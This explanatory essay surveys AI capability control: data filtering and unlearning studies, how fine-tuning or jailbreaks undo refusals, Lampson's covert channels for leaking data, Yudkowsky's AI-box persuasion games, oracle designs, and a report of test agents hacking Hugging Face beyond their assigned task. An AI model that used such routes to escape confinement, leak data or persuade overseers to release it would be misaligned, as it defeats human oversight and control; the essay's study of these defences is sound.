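# Limiting what AI systems can do, and AI hidden in ordinary software

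## What an AI system is made of, and who might misuse it

AI capability control is the practice of keeping an AI system safe by limiting what it can do. Developers may try to remove a dangerous ability from the system, run the system on a computer with few outside connections, monitor its behaviour, or decide who can use it. Writers on the subject usually distinguish capability control from alignment, the attempt to give a system the aims its makers want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have recommended capability control only as a supplement to alignment.

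Can limits of this kind keep a capable system safe, even one whose aims conflict with them? And what would stop a government or a criminal from hiding a capable AI model in a harmless-looking program, such as a game or video player, so that it runs on other people's machines without their knowledge? The questions are related because every limit depends on someone who controls the machine and wants the limit to hold. When a model is hidden, the machine's owner does not know there is anything to limit, and the person who hid it does not want to limit it.

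### The weights and the program that runs them

Ordinary software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas a chatbot relies on a model that learned from examples. Most leading models today are built this way, using a method called deep learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a strength, expressed as a number. Training adjusts these numbers, called parameters, until the model's output improves. Once training has fixed the parameters, the file that holds them is called the model's weights.

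In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published *microgpt*, a 200-line program that reduces the process to its essentials. It trains a model with 4,192 parameters, which all start as random numbers, on a list of 32,000 first names. At each step the program picks a name, and the model has to predict every letter from the letters before it. The program then computes the loss, a measure of error equal to −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the letter that came next. It uses calculus to work out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjusts all of them accordingly. There are 27 symbols to choose from (the alphabet and a marker for the end of a name), so blind guessing gives a loss of −log(1/27), or about 3.3. After 1,000 steps the loss is around 2.37, and the model produces plausible names such as "kamon" and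 "vialan". Names often start with a consonant, and the model's output reflects this, although the pattern is stored somewhere in the 4,192 parameters and not written in any line of the program.

Inference means running a trained model to get output from it. The weights no longer change. The program cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. At the end stands one score for every token that might come next. The program turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

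p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting with the name "temperature". If only two tokens were in the running, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would get a probability of about 73% at T = 1 and about 88% at T = 0.5, so a low temperature makes the output more predictable. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A chatbot's whole answer comes about in this way, one token at a time.

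Running a language model takes very little code. *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (Carlini, 2023) presents a program, about a page long, that runs GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About 700 bytes do the matrix arithmetic, 600 define the structure of the network, and 300 load the weights, which are stored on disk as a flat list of numbers. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, remarked that essentially nothing was missing "except for the actual model weights". The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.6 billion parameters, which at four bytes each make a file about two million times the length of his program. The same program also runs the smaller versions, so someone can get a better model by replacing a small weight file with the largest one, without changing the code.

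A commercial service needs far more engineering than this, to handle many requests at once and to spread a model with hundreds of billions of parameters over many chips. Karpathy holds that all of this extra engineering is for efficiency and doesn't change the core method. Prices support his view. His earlier project nanochat contains training, inference and a chat page in around 8,000 lines of publicly available code, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *nanochat* (October 2025). About $100 of rented computer time is enough to train a model with it that can hold an almost coherent conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, spent on data, specialist labour and computing. A thief would therefore mostly want an AI company's weights.

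The phrase "AI code" is misleading because an expert can't find the dangerous part of an AI system by reading it. The inference program performs matrix multiplication of a kind also used in photo editors and translation apps. The weights are billions of numbers, none of which means anything by itself. No single line in the file writes malicious software, so nobody can remove that ability by deleting a line. Researchers have techniques for examining the inside of a model, but its workings remain poorly understood, and the main way to learn what a model can do is to run it.

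A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same file as the rest of what it learned. Companies add it after the first round of training by training the model further on chosen conversations and scored answers. This changes the weights in much the same way as the first round did, so anyone who can edit the weights can also change how the model responds to harmful requests.

### From text to action

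On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a separate program that runs the model in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a description of the tools. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it.

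Everything an agent does to the world goes through this loop and then through the computer it runs on. The computer supplies processors and memory, and its operating system controls which files a program may open and whether it may use the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an agent's access, meaning the channels and resources within its reach, from its permissions, such as the authority to execute code or make payments. An agent with access to a cloud computing account has opportunities to set up new machines or copy its own weights elsewhere, but a customer service chatbot does not, even if it runs on the same weights.

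Until recently, AI agents were run by companies and programmers. By February 2026 there was a family of agents that people ran at home, nicknamed "Claws" after a program called OpenClaw. According to Willison (2026), they generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, act on direct instructions and can also schedule tasks. An agent loop on a home computer can use a model whose weights are on the same disk, or it can send each request over the internet to a company's model. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to limit what the agent does.

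### Whose computer holds the weights

Most people use AI as a service. The weights of a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, stay in data centres under the developer's control. Users send requests to those data centres and receive only the answers. The company can therefore inspect every request, withhold an answer, suspend an account, or replace the model overnight with one that behaves better, though it may not do these things well.

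An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. DeepSeek's models and many of Alibaba's Qwen models are examples. Small ones do not need special equipment; Willison has run a model with four billion parameters on his phone. Once the file is on a private machine, requests can stay on that machine, and the developer never sees them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits open-weight models with large benefits for research and business, especially for people with modest means. It also says that developers cannot recall a released model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where nobody is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the spread of risk after a release as irreversible, so its priorities include testing such models against deliberate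 retraining by people who want to misuse them.

Other arrangements lie between these two. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sorts the ways of subverting a model by the access each requires. Anyone who can type to a model can try a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past its refusals. Retraining the model requires more access, at least a service that lets customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Interfering directly with its internal calculations requires the weights themselves. Someone who steals a closed model's weights is, for practical purposes, in the same position as its designers, so the model stays closed only as long as the company keeps the weights secure.

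### Two adversaries

Alignment and capability are separate properties. In the narrow technical sense that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use, a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Its capability is what it can do, whatever its aims. An obedient chatbot may be bad at programming, and one that programs very well may pursue a goal its makers never asked for. An aligned system can also cause harm if the person instructing it has harmful aims.

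Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, classify dangers by asking who has the bad intent, because the defences differ with the answer. In misuse the adversary is the user, who deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by helping with an attack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. "Knowingly" demands less here than it seems to. Shah and colleagues stretch the word to cover a bias that training has left in the model, and harm that the system makes no attempt to conceal, so one can use their definition without deciding whether a machine has a mind. (Plain mistakes form a third group, and harms for which no single party is at fault form a fourth.)

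The Google DeepMind plan is to keep dangerous abilities out of hostile users' reach. The company guards the weights against theft, trains the model to refuse, monitors requests and reserves the riskiest functions for people it has vetted. To deal with misalignment, Shah and colleagues would first try to train an aligned model. If that fails, they would use an approach from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, much as a bank might treat a clerk who has keys to the vault and may be stealing. Both threats can occur together, for example if a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy its weights outside the company.

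There is more evidence of misuse than of loss of control. Misuse is already common, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminal groups and attackers with links to states use general-purpose AI in their operations. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The report concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities this would require, but an incident in July weakened that conclusion. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that agents OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The agents were acting well beyond the test their operators had set, although this was not a permanent loss of control.

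Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's main argument is that aligning AI systems can make them more useful to people who want to misuse them. The argument concerns hypothetical future systems that surpass humans at virtually all intellectual work. A would-be dictator needs an AI that follows instructions reliably, and much alignment research aims to produce that reliability. They grant that a properly aligned system might refuse to serve a dictator, but doubt that developers can count on it. Users already find ways round the refusals of present models, and customers do not want an assistant that resists them. Some safety researchers also want systems to accept correction from outside, but such systems can be corrected towards bad ends. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. For today's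 systems, they suggest only that a milder version of the tradeoff may exist. That seems hard to deny, since a model that follows instructions well is also more useful to fraudsters.

If an ability is truly missing from a model's weights, neither a hostile user nor a misaligned system can use it. Most safety measures leave the ability in place and obstruct its use, so their effectiveness depends largely on whom they are meant to stop. Suppose a company has an assistant that writes programs and runs them on its server, and the company disconnects the tool that runs them. The assistant can still write a program, but nothing happens until a person has read it and decided to run it. This is a serious obstacle for a misaligned system, which can now do damage only if that person fails to notice something harmful in its output. But it hardly hinders a criminal customer, who can ask for a program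 that steals passwords, copy it to his own laptop and run it there.

Identity checks, by contrast, can stop a criminal, at least until he finds a false name, but not a misaligned assistant, which can do harm while working for an honest customer who has passed them. If the criminal has the model's weights on his own computer, neither identity checks nor removing the model's access to a command line will work, because he would have to apply these measures himself. He can reconnect the model to a command line with a short program, and no company is there to ask for his name.

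## What it means to limit a capability

A capability limit is any measure that makes an AI system less able to do something, rather than less inclined to do it. A bank limits its clerks in this sense when it changes the lock on its vault, but not when it tries to hire only honest ones.

Bostrom drew the same distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which concerns hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. He contrasted capability control with motivation selection, which restricts what a system is motivated to do. *Capability control method*, a short encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, lists his four kinds of capability control. Boxing lets a system affect the outside world only through chosen channels. Incentive methods put the system in a situation where good behaviour benefits it. In one unusual version, anthropic capture, the system behaves well because it might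 be inside a simulation whose operators reward good behaviour. Stunting limits the system's intellect or the information it receives. Tripwires are tests that automatically stop the system when they detect a forbidden ability or action.

Incentives don't fit the definition of a capability limit well, because a system that behaves well for a reward is still as able to do harm as before. Stunting, which means limiting a system's intellect, fits the definition exactly, but Bostrom pointed out that it also makes the system less useful.

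Developers now limit real AI systems in several ways. They can limit what is in the weights by keeping certain text out of the training data or by later training the model to lose what it had learned. They can also limit the model's surroundings, for example by giving an agent no internet connection or requiring a person's approval before it spends money. Limits on access determine who can use a model and which functions they can use, while limits on computing power restrict the chips available to run or train it. Someone who steals the weights still needs chips, though a small model needs few. Of the other limits, only those in the weights remain in the stolen copy, and they last until the thief manages to retrain the model.

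### Cannot, will not and may not

Suppose someone asks three chatbots how to make a nerve agent, and none gives him a working method. The three may seem equally safe to him.

The first chatbot *cannot* help because its developer left the relevant chemistry out of the training data. It may still answer, but the answer will be wrong or empty. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried leaving out medicine, and one of their models called bone cysts "a type of bacteria" when asked about them.

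The second model learned the chemistry along with everything else, but the company then trained it to refuse, so it *will not* help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes an argument that this kind of training often works as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. A jailbreak or some retraining can undo this training, which in Bostrom's terms is closer to motivation selection than to capability control.

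The third model would answer, but a separate filter checks requests and replies and blocks this request. The user isn't allowed to have the answer, but he can still get it if he finds a wording that the filter misses or obtains a copy of the model without the filter. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), which proposes a model with some parts that run only for authorised users, warns operators against overstating this sort of protection. Blocking a part shows only that the part did not run; the rest of the model may have a similar ability, and a user may be able to draw it out.

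A missing ability and a suppressed one can look identical in an ordinary test. One way to tell them apart is to train the model a little further on text unrelated to the subject. If the ability comes back, it must already have been in the weights, because the new text could not have supplied it.

### The case for capability limits

Anyone who wants to rely on capability limits for safety needs four premises:

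1. The harm requires an ability that developers can identify.
2. Developers can withhold that ability without losing what the system is for.
3. The limit holds against pressure from the system and from its users.
4. Everyone able to run such a system applies the limit.

The case fails if any of these claims is false. Experiments on training data mainly test whether developers can identify an ability and withhold it without giving up too much, though they also give some idea of how long a limit built into the weights lasts.

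Some harms depend on an identifiable ability much more clearly than others. Making a biological weapon takes specialised facts and techniques, while writing a fraudulent email takes the same ability as writing any other email. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest a related distinction between knowledge and propensities in *Deep Ignorance*. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents should remove the knowledge. A propensity such as producing abusive text needs no precise knowledge, and earlier attempts to prevent it by filtering had mixed results, with some filtered models easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. This distinction is a hypothesis, but it fits the experiments so far.

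### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted some of the models to lack knowledge related to biological threats, so they flagged every training document that contained at least two terms from a list. Another language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the subject. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the total in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier scored the flagged documents from the final phase and the harmless ones were kept, which roughly halved the amount of text removed in that phase. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

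The result was hard to measure. The usual test uses multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous work. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when blind guessing should score 25%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss in general knowledge or common sense.

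The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights once, after a batch of examples. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens.

However, the result has a large gap, because the filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. An agent with a search tool could fetch such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add little. That seems right for facts that anyone can look up, but less so for tasks that require combining many papers correctly.

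Requiring an attacker to run 10,000 training steps provides very little protection if one counts only the cost of the chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip, or $50 of rented time, assuming the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand, and they expect the text to be the real obstacle. The collection they used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it consists of fairly harmless material. The difficulty of obtaining such text might deter a lone criminal, but it would not deter a government laboratory.

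The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak by commercial standards and could not hold a conversation, so it was unclear whether filtering would work as well on larger ones. Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering has a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. A token filter can remove a passing mention of *E. coli* from an article about growing vegetables in water and keep the rest. On medical text, their largest model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they discarded whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

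In Rathi and Radford's tests, the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They got slightly worse at biology, the neighbouring subject, and no worse at other sciences or the humanities. After the same refusal training, the model trained on the most thoroughly filtered data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. Some researchers had feared that a model without the dangerous knowledge could not learn to recognise and refuse dangerous questions. Rathi and Radford think the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easy. The model trained with whole documents removed did badly after refusal training, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

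Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and left all viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, with a bigger drop in the larger models, and performance on other proteins hardly changed. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79.

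Filtering worked less well here than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in large part because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. The cost of recovery rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. They also found that a model trained without data on one family of viruses did not make up for the gap by learning from other families. So they suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as filtering it, which could work for data that nobody has published yet.

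### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge from a finished one, which researchers call unlearning. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, adds small trainable components that scramble the network's internal activity on dangerous text and leave its activity on harmless text unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their unfiltered model, and on multiple-choice questions about risky biology it suppressed the right answers slightly better than filtering did.

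When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken model quickly recovered its knowledge of risky biology, while the filtered models stayed as they were. By the test described earlier, circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept the models from learning it. A company that fine-tunes a circuit-broken model on its own paperwork could undo the safeguard by accident.

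Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal response to unwanted text towards random noise. RMU made their 1.8-billion-parameter model much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models. But the RMU model also recovered fastest when retrained, needing about one thirteenth of the training text that the most thoroughly filtered model needed. Testing the models without retraining them would therefore have wrongly ranked RMU as the most effective limit.

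Unlearning is still useful. Unlike filtering alone, circuit breaking made it hard for a model to use a dangerous passage in its prompt, and the two together resisted several attacks better than either did separately. No defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, but this often raised its score on the dangerous questions, perhaps because even false biology made it better at guessing answers in a biology exam.

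### Repairing and attacking software

Limiting a capability is easier in biology than in computer security. Most customers never need the riskiest parts of virology, but a programmer repairing a security fault does the same things as an attacker until the last step, when she fixes the fault instead of using it. Consider a program that copies a visitor's name into a space with room for 50 letters and never checks the length. A longer name overwrites memory that the program uses for something else, and a carefully chosen one may let the visitor take over the machine. To repair the program, a programmer has to notice the missing check and understand what an overlong name would do. She will probably write such a name herself, to confirm the fault and later to test her repair.

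Security specialists call knowledge of this sort dual-use. A model that can't recognise the missing check is a poor programming assistant, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. The knowledge is also spread across an enormous amount of ordinary text, such as manuals, bug reports and published software fixes. Filtering out instructions for breaking into particular systems might hold back a beginner, but no filter could remove an understanding of how programs fail without removing much of programming. The premise that developers can withhold an ability without losing what the system is for therefore looks false for cyber skill, at least if everyone gets the same model.

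Perhaps not everyone should have access to the same capabilities. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note that serving different models to different users would resolve the dilemma, but training several models costs too much. They instead add modules to a single network and steer what it learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module. Switching off a module gives roughly the model that would have resulted from filtering that subject out of the training data. They tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, with models of up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, filtering weakened the targeted ability more and more, with little effect on other abilities, and the modular models behaved in nearly the same way.

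This approach can slow a model's learning in general. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports attempts to confine biology to removable parameters in models trained on Wikipedia. With an early method of this kind, the model finished training at about the level that a model trained on loosely filtered text had reached in a fifth of the time. A cybersecurity module can also hold only what the developer manages to steer into it, so switching it off might not stop a strong programming model from finding faults in programs.

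The protection also depends on what the company does with the file. If it publishes the weights without the module, the public gets a model that cannot do the task until someone retrains it. If it keeps the complete model and switches the module off for most customers, those customers are only denied access to the module, and anyone who steals the file gets the module too.

### Limiting control and knowledge instead of intelligence

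Developers can also leave a skill in place and limit what the system can act on. Hendrik Luuk, a computational scientist at the drug company Pfizer, made a general argument for this in November 2026 in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. The paper distinguishes intelligence, knowledge and control, which people often confuse. Intelligence is how well a system picks out hypotheses that prove correct, given a fixed amount of knowledge and computing. Knowledge is what the system can read without running experiments or gaining new permissions, including documents it can look up. Control is the set of actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access.

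He combines them in the expression

IKC + KC + C

where I, K and C stand for intelligence, knowledge and control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term represents new discoveries, the second the use of existing know-how, and the third plain power, such as that of a dictator of ordinary ability. With all three at 1 the total is 3. Setting intelligence to 0 leaves 2, setting knowledge to 0 leaves 1, and setting control to 0 leaves nothing. So control comes out as the best thing to limit. But that follows from the way Luuk wrote the expression, and he presents it as an accounting device and not as a measured law.

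The argument behind it concerns "fast takeoff", the idea that a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe within days or weeks of its creation. Luuk breaks this into several conditions. A superintelligent system must exist, and it must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly. It must then quickly use that knowledge to gain control over something decisive. Together, the knowledge and control must make it competent to cause the catastrophe, and it must misuse that competence. Luuk disputes the two steps that depend on speed. New knowledge about the physical world requires experiments, which take months or years however clever the experimenter is, and control over important machinery can require approvals that one persuasive conversation won't obtain.

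He tests this with a simulation in which agents search for useful discoveries among many useless ones. An agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. At each step the agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

β + (1 − β)r

For a strong agent with β = 0.9 and a weak one with β = 0.1, this gives chances of 95% and 55% when half of the hypotheses are productive, so the strong agent is only 1.7 times as fast. When 5% are productive, the chances are 90.5% and 14.5%, and the strong agent is about six times as fast. As the productive share r approaches zero, the advantage rises toward a limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Intelligence therefore matters most where good ideas are rare, but each test still takes time to run.

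Luuk then added gates, which are approvals that delay the most important steps. The table gives the average time each agent took to finish, in the simulation's own units. A test takes 1 unit in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one.

| Setting | Weak agent (β = 0.1) | Strong agent (β = 0.9) | Strong agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
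| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Gates slow the strong agent proportionally more because it otherwise wastes little time. Luuk takes this as support for restricting control. But the same results also support the rival policy, since in the digital setting gates made the strong agent about five times slower, while replacing it with the weak agent made the work more than eight times slower. Even with gates, the strong agent finished well before the weak agent did without them.

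Luuk considers the objection that developers should limit a system's intelligence rather than its control and knowledge, and gives several answers. If takeoff is fast, nobody could lower a running system's intelligence in time, and if it is slow, limits on control and knowledge also have time to work. Companies are trying to raise general ability, so they will resist lowering it. He also cites Bostrom's point that if one developer radically stunts its system, someone else's will set off the intelligence explosion. These answers are reasonable, but the last two also apply to his own proposal. Luuk says that commercial pressure favours agents with broad permissions and discourages slow approvals. A careless rival can also skip the approvals.

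Other objections concern knowledge. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might be able to work out what it needs from little evidence. Luuk replies that even a good theory has to be tested by experiment, which can take decades. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. Another objection is that people may have already published enough information to cause a catastrophe. Luuk says control would then matter even more. He grants that his argument is weakest where everything is digital, because tests there run at computer speed and an agent may act before anyone can respond. He proposes requiring a physical step, such as a key or a second person's approval, before the most dangerous actions.

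All of this assumes that the operator wants the restrictions. When someone runs a downloaded model on his own computer, the only one of Luuk's limits that still applies is whatever the developer left out of the weights.

The simulation also assumes that the gates hold, so an agent can postpone an approval but never forge or bypass one. Luuk considers the objection that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw and that a superintelligent agent will find it. He accepts that if this were true, restricting control would be futile and alignment would be the only protection. But he doesn't think it follows from superintelligence alone. The agent would have to locate the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and finish before the defenders reacted. Whether it could do so depends on how the particular system is built.

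## Whether a capable system can be confined

Confinement, or sandboxing, is what Bostrom called boxing, and Luuk's case for restricting control depends on it. Computer scientists were working on the problem decades before capable AI existed.

### A program that must not leak

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer running someone else's program on private data, as a firm might run a stranger's tax program on its accounts. The firm can stop the program from opening other files, but it has to hand over the accounts, and the program might secretly pass them to the person who wrote it. The confinement problem is how to stop such a program from transmitting information to anyone except the customer. Lampson wanted a solution that would hold for any program, however malicious, and he accepted that some programs would not work under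 confinement. He noted that a leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a wrong answer, which gives the customer evidence that something is wrong.

The program can leak the accounts through storage by writing them to a file that its author opens later. It can also leak them through a channel it needs for its work, such as the bill. If the bill can be any amount from $10.00 to $10.99, the choice among 100 amounts can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for those that nobody intended for communication at all. For example, the program can switch between heavy and light use of the processor, and a second program, run by the author on the same machine, can detect the changes in speed.

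Noise doesn't close a covert channel. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the information through reliably as long as the program's effect on the system is not zero. Suppose the author's program reads each signal correctly only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Information theory gives the capacity of such a channel as

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per signal. With p = 0.51 this is about 0.0003, so each reliable bit takes about 3,500 signals. At 100 signals per second, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about two and a half hours. The weights of a small AI model, at four billion bytes, would take about 35,000 years. A very slow channel can therefore be harmless for one secret and disastrous for another.

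Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, in which a confined program never calls any other program. He thought this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information, so he allowed calls to programs that the customer trusts or also confines. The operating system must be trusted, and it must block every channel through which information could leak. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find all of these channels in a system of even moderate complexity. The customer can fix in advance what goes into the known channels, for example by agreeing on the bill beforehand and making the program run at a set pace. This can take a lot of resources, and a less demanding option is to limit how much each channel can carry and accept a small leak.

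Lampson's customer can safely read the program's answer, because the danger is in what reaches other people. With a capable AI, the answer itself may be dangerous. It might persuade the customer to do something foolish, or be a harmful program that he runs.

### The gatekeeper

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in 2002 that a superhuman AI could persuade people to release it from any confinement. He was answering people who wanted to keep such a system on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. Several of them said nothing it wrote could make them release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private online chat while one of them played the gatekeeper.

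Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Each conversation had to last at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for keeping the AI in the box. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, although the rules allowed them to decide in advance to refuse, for any reason or none.

Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper must keep talking and must accept the AI player's account of any test he runs. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has supplied one.

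Neither player may reveal what happened in the conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop readers from looking at the transcript and deciding that they would have held out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he said only that he had used no special trick and had done it "the hard way". He also reported playing three more games after people started offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped playing.

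These games are weak evidence that boxing fails. There were only five, and Yudkowsky played the AI in all of them and lost the last two. Because of the secrecy, nobody can tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that would work on a real operator or to something specific to the game, such as the wish for an interesting ending. A gatekeeper in the first two games risked $10 or $20 by saying yes, while a real one might risk a catastrophe. He also had no colleagues to consult, and the rules didn't allow him to ask a friend. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

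But a real system might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, and it could try many times. If each conversation independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one release in 100 conversations would be 63%. The games give some reason to distrust a gatekeeper's confidence, since at least two people who could not imagine being persuaded were persuaded within an evening.

### Simulated worlds and oracles

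An AI that knows nothing about people should find it harder to manipulate them. In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "leakproof singularity", with "singularity" meaning a rapid rise to superhuman intelligence. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), an audience member's account, his four rules for developers were to create the AI in a simulated world, give it no input from outside, include no "red pills" and go slowly. In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill shows the hero that his world is a simulation.

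Language models break the rule about outside input from the start, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Even if developers followed all four rules, they would have to look into the simulation to get anything useful from it, and whatever they saw could influence them. Chalmers was more pessimistic in *The Singularity*, the paper he based on the talk. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape from a virtual world almost certainly would.

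Since some information has to come out of a confined system, another approach is to restrict its form. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracles, AIs that act on the world only by answering questions. They analysed several ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. People act on the answers they get, so an oracle with aims of its own could choose answers to influence what they do.

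One later design is meant to remove the motive for this. A random device occasionally seals an answer so that nobody reads it, and a machine scores only the sealed answers, by comparing them with what happens. If the oracle's only goal is a high score, it gains nothing from an answer that changes people's behaviour, because answers that people read aren't scored. The design works for questions whose answers become known anyway, such as next month's copper price. Because it also depends on the oracle's goals, it is closer to alignment than to confinement.

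### One bit or eight million

Limiting the length of an oracle's answers restricts the harm it can do, whatever its aims. Suppose a mining company has satisfied itself that two drilling sites are safe and asks the oracle which to choose. The answer carries one bit. A malicious oracle can pick the worse site and waste the company's money, but it can't make the company do anything that the company had not already considered and accepted.

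An answer of k bits selects one of 2ᵏ possibilities. With three bits there are eight, and the company could study all of them before asking. With 30 bits there are more than a billion, and studying them at one minute each would take about 2,000 years.

Suppose the company asks for a program to control the drill. A one-megabyte program contains about eight million bits, and any of them may matter. On the processors in most office computers, the instruction "jump if less" differs by a single bit from "jump if greater or equal". One changed bit could therefore reverse the test that stops the drill when the pressure gets too high. The company could insist on yes-or-no answers and ask for the program one bit at a time, but after eight million questions it would have the same program as if it had received it all at once.

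Short answers also don't protect users when one of the possible answers is unacceptable. If the question is whether a new drug is safe, a false "yes" can kill people. The company in the example was protected because it had examined both options before asking. That is possible for a choice of drilling sites, but much of what customers want from AI, such as software, reports and designs, is too long for anyone to examine every possible version in advance.

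### Boxes that check one another

If people can't check a system's answers, other AI systems might be able to. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that developers could build several slightly different oracles and show people an answer only when all of them agreed. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes leaving the checking entirely to AI systems. Many very different superintelligences would be kept in separate boxes, unable to communicate with humans or directly with one another. Each can submit a proof that it is aligned, request changes to itself, and judge the others' proofs and requests without seeing their judgements. It can also report hidden messages in a submission, and the operators shut down any system that the others catch sending one. Systems gain reputation for correct judgements, and a system is released only if it has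 a high reputation and several others with high reputations have accepted its proof.

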